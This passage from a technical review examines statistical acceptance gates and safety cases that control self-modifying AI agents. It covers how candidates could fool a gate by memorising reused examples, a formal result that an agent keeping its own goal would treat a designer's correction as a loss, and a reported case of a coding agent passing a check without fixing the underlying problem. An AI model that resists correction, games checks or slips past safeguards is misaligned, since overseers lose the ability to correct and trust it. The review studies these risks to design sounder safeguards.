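TRUST, the gate that limits the share of bad changes among those accepted, handles reuse by demanding more evidence from examples it has used before. Gao and colleagues convert each score difference D, which lies between −1 and 1, into Y = (1 + D)/2. With a margin of ε, a candidate is unacceptable if its average Y is at most p = (1 − ε)/2. The evidence for the candidate is the product, over all examples tested so far, of

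1 + η × (Y − u)/u, where u = p + ζβ.

Here η is the size of the bet, ζ is the probability that the next example is one the gate has used before, and β is the strength of the correction. Each factor exceeds 1 only if Y exceeds u, so a larger β makes the test harder to pass.

In the main experiments, ε was 0.10 and β was 0.01, so p was 0.45 and u rose to at most 0.46. That corresponds to a loss of 8 points, compared with 10 without the correction, so once the gate has used every example, a candidate must show that it loses less than 8 points. The gate works through the examples quickly. If each round uses 40 of the 200 examples, about 20% of those drawn in the second round are repeats, 36% in the third and 89% in the eleventh.

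With these settings, the guarantee assumes that a candidate that truly loses 10 points or more loses at least 8 on average on the repeated examples. A candidate that had memorised the answers to those examples would badly violate this assumption. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to find the right β from data.

They did test several values of β with one benchmark and model. Without the correction, 23.3% of accepted changes brought no gain, compared with 10% when β was 0.01 and none when it was 0.03. The average gain was 11.0 points without the correction and 11.6 points when β was 0.01. This is only weak evidence that the correction removes the bias from reuse, because a larger β also acts like a smaller margin. A β of 0.03 cuts the margin from 10 points to 4 on repeated examples. In the experiment described earlier, reducing the margin itself to 5 points also eliminated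 acceptances that brought no gain.

### New draws from the same pool

Wu and colleagues do not need this correction, because they draw a new random sample for each confirmation and certify performance only on the pool they sample from. In the coin-toss example, a candidate that knew all 200 answers would earn a certificate that was correct for that pool but provided no evidence about new questions.

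The two confirmations in the image-classifier run used 19,661 and 19,624 distinct images from a pool of 49,968. About 7,700 images would appear in both by chance, which doesn't affect the guarantee for the pool. The accepted change gained 11.95 points on the sample from the pool and 11.99 points on the separate audit images, so the result carried over to images outside the pool. However, the proposer chose its candidates using other data and the run had only two confirmations, so there was little chance to overfit the pool.

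Collecting fresh data is the more general solution. Cai and colleagues require new reference data after every accepted change. The old data helped select the new version, so they may overstate its performance. The old data also show which tasks the previous version failed, and the new version may fail different ones.

### Who judges a new goal

A system that can change its goal raises the question of which goal should judge the change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three kinds of agent:

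- A hedonistic agent values each future outcome by the goal it will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent uses its present goal, but assumes that changing the goal won't change how it acts.
- A realistic agent uses its present goal and predicts correctly how it would act with the new one.

Suppose a cleaning robot expects to earn 0.7 units of utility a day for the next ten days. It could replace its goal with one that gives every outcome the maximum of 1 unit a day. With the new goal, it would have no reason to clean and would stop.

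| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 7 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 7 | 7 | Either |
| Realistic | 7 | 0 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal on purpose, and the ignorant agent may change its goal by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal realistic agent makes only changes that keep its future behaviour optimal as judged by its original goal.

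A realistic agent also has reason to protect a mistaken goal. If the designer gave the robot the wrong goal and later tried to correct it, the robot would count the correction as a loss. The stability this result offers is therefore desirable only if the original goal was right or people can change it from outside.

The proof also requires the agent to choose perfectly, and small mistakes can add up to a large change. For example, goals can be represented as directions on a flat surface, so that behaviour that serves one goal perfectly has a value under another equal to the cosine of the angle between them. Turning the goal by 10° then loses 1.5% of the value under the previous goal. An agent that overlooks losses this small could make nine such turns in the same direction, judging each by its latest goal. Its behaviour would then be at 90° to the original goal and have no value under it,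 although the nine losses add up to only about 14%.

In Wu and colleagues' design, the goal belongs to the protected layer, so every candidate faces the original standard until people change it.

### When accepted changes alter the tasks

Even if the evaluator and the goal stay fixed, an accepted change can alter the tasks the system receives. Suppose an agent solves 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and four-fifths of its tasks are easy, for an overall score of 80%. A candidate solves 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, which would raise the score to 86% on the same mix of tasks. After the update, users trust the agent more and bring it hard tasks half the time. Its score falls to 72.5%, although it is better at both kinds of task. A fall in the average score after an update therefore does not by itself show that the gate made an error.

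Conversely, if users stop bringing tasks that the new version handles badly, its average score may rise even though it has become less capable.

Cai and colleagues measure this change by total variation distance, the share of tasks that would have to be replaced to turn the old mix into the new one. In the example, it is 30%. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so replacing a share v of the tasks can lower the average by at most v. If the gate guarantees a gain g on the present tasks, the gain after users respond is at least g − v. In the example, this bound is 6 − 30 = −24 points, which is cautious, since the actual change was −7.5 points.

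The gate can use this bound to decide whether to accept a candidate only if it has an upper limit on v before anyone uses the candidate. That limit therefore can't come from data collected after the update.

The deductions also add up over a deployment, so the total guaranteed gain has to exceed the total deduction. If the gate accepts ten changes, each with a guaranteed gain of 2 points, the total guaranteed gain is 20 points on a fixed mix of tasks. But if the mix changes by up to 1% after each of 40 decisions, whether because of the agent or for other reasons, the total deduction is 40 points and the theorem no longer guarantees any gain.

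### What remains unproved about this feedback

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* addresses the same feedback with SEA, an agent design that keeps its language model fixed and tests each change to the agent's harness against a shared error budget. Sengupta starts from research on performative prediction, which studies models whose use affects the data later used to judge them.

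The feedback is sometimes harmless. Suppose an agent sets the length of its answers to match what users expect, and users come to expect 100 words plus half the length they currently get. Starting from 100 words, the length rises to 150, then 175, and settles at 200. If users instead expect 100 words plus 1.1 times the current length, answers grow without limit. The loop is stable only if users' expectations respond weakly enough to the current length. The classical guarantees might therefore still hold in this setting, so Sengupta describes them as uncertified.

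SEA's gate runs both versions on the same tasks and accepts the candidate if

(lower bound on its gain) − ε × W ≥ −(tolerated loss).

Here ε is an assumed limit on how strongly a change affects the environment, and W is the distance between the two versions' rewards. For example, if the candidate earns 0.10 more on every task, W is 0.10, and with ε at 0.5 the gate deducts 0.05 from the lower bound.

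This correction has a serious gap because a candidate might earn exactly the same rewards as the incumbent on the shared tasks but attract much harder tasks after the update. W would then be zero, and the gate would deduct nothing. The deduction also grows with the size of the improvement, even if the tasks never change. Sengupta doesn't claim a proof of safety, and notes that the correction relies on a known limit for ε. If the tolerated loss is above zero, small losses can also accumulate through bio-creep.

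The experiments don't test SEA's gate for harness changes either, because it took too long. On 52 software-engineering tasks, SEA's other mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, but each result comes from a single run.

### When improvement is feasible

Cai and colleagues prove more about individual decisions than Sengupta does, provided the necessary data and limits are available. They also ask whether a reliable gate will have anything to accept, a question they first addressed under the title *Safe Harness Self-Evolution*.

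Reachability here is the probability that one run of the proposer produces a change that meets a given target. If reachability is P, the chance that N independent runs produce at least one such change is 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ. If P is 5% and N is 20, that chance is 64%, and no gate can have a higher chance of finding a qualifying change among those runs.

An update can also reduce reachability for later versions. In the earlier case of a successful update that ends all further progress, Cai and colleagues compare two systems that behave identically until after that update. Both start by solving one of four tasks and learn a second. One then learns a third, while the other never improves again. No test at the first decision could distinguish them, so a certificate for an update can't in general guarantee that improvement will continue.

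A gate can also block improvements. In an experiment on data-science programming problems, three methods of proposing changes each produced 96 outputs. On a separate set of audit tasks, 26% to 39% of each method's outputs appeared to meet the target, but the gate approved only 2 of the 288. It had only 48 validation tasks for each of four groups of candidates, which was often too few to confirm a real effect. Fresh runs later showed that one rejected candidate improved the score on the audit tasks by at least 5.6 points.

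The experiment supports the claim that a lack of evidence can stall improvement, but it doesn't establish how many good changes the gate missed. The estimated shares are very imprecise, and the lowest has a range of 3% to 48%. The target also allowed an average change of up to 50 points on tasks the agent had previously solved, so a candidate could meet the target and still be worse overall.

The gate's own rule can also create a ceiling on improvement. Suppose an agent solves 97% of its tasks, and the rule permits an average change of 4 points on those solved tasks. To be safe, the rule treats this whole allowance as a loss and deducts about 3.9 points from the candidate's gain. The agent can improve by at most 3 points, so the rule can't approve any candidate. A rule that measures each candidate's actual losses can still approve improvements beyond this point.

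### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects changes by benchmark score, without a certificate. It keeps an archive of coding agents and is more likely to choose a higher-scoring agent as the parent of the next candidate. Over 80 rounds, its best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

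Choosing the agent with the highest score somewhat exaggerates progress. If 80 equally good agents each solved half of 200 tasks on average, with independent results, the best would score about 59% by chance. The rise on SWE-bench is too large to be luck alone, but the winning agent still needs to be tested on new tasks. The developers also found that an agent could pass a check without fixing the problem the check was meant to detect.

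*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) notes that an archive keeps alternative lines of development, so a bad change to one agent doesn't end the search. But any method that selects by measured performance can still accept changes that fit the test too closely or make the agent worse at older tasks.

Two successors described earlier, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, mainly changed how the search works. Cai and colleagues describe other systems that focus more on deciding which changes to accept. Self-Harness requires a higher score on at least one of two sets of tasks and no decline on the other. MOSS tests changes against failures that occurred in use, asks the user for approval, and can restore the old version if the new one fails its health checks. These rules catch some harmful changes, but they don't limit the total risk over a deployment. If Self-Harness uses the same held-out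 tasks for every decision, those tasks will also become a less reliable test over time.

### Release gates and safety cases

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies strict checks to a narrower kind of self-modification. Each new capability must pass tests that the developers specified in advance. The system can propose changes only to its policy rules. It may automatically apply a change that tightens the rules, but a person must approve any change that loosens them. The system also closes proposals whose predicted effects turn out to be wrong.

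If every automatic change to the system's rules removes permissions or leaves them as they are, no number of these changes can permit anything the original rules prohibited. The gate needs no risk budget for this guarantee. However, a series of tighter rules could make the system useless, and a rule that blocked an emergency action could be dangerous. When the system needs more permissions, its progress also depends on how quickly and how well people review its proposals.

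The developers checked one safety property, that no action goes ahead without a token from a control component, across about a million reachable states of a simplified model. They also broke the model deliberately and confirmed that the checker found the fault. But the model covers only how the components coordinate, not what the learned components do. If the control component allows an agent to send email, the proof doesn't show whether a particular email is harmful.

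A safety case can address some of these gaps. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. For a self-modifying system, the safety case could cover the assumptions a gate depends on, for example that no candidate can access the ledger, that the test data are fresh and that the tasks have changed by no more than a stated amount.

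A safety case written before a run describes the system as it is then. Changes accepted during the run could give the system new ways around its safeguards, so the case should specify which measurements would stop the run and require a new case. Reviewers can also make mistakes, and the risk of a fatal mistake grows with each case they approve, just as it grows with each change a gate accepts.
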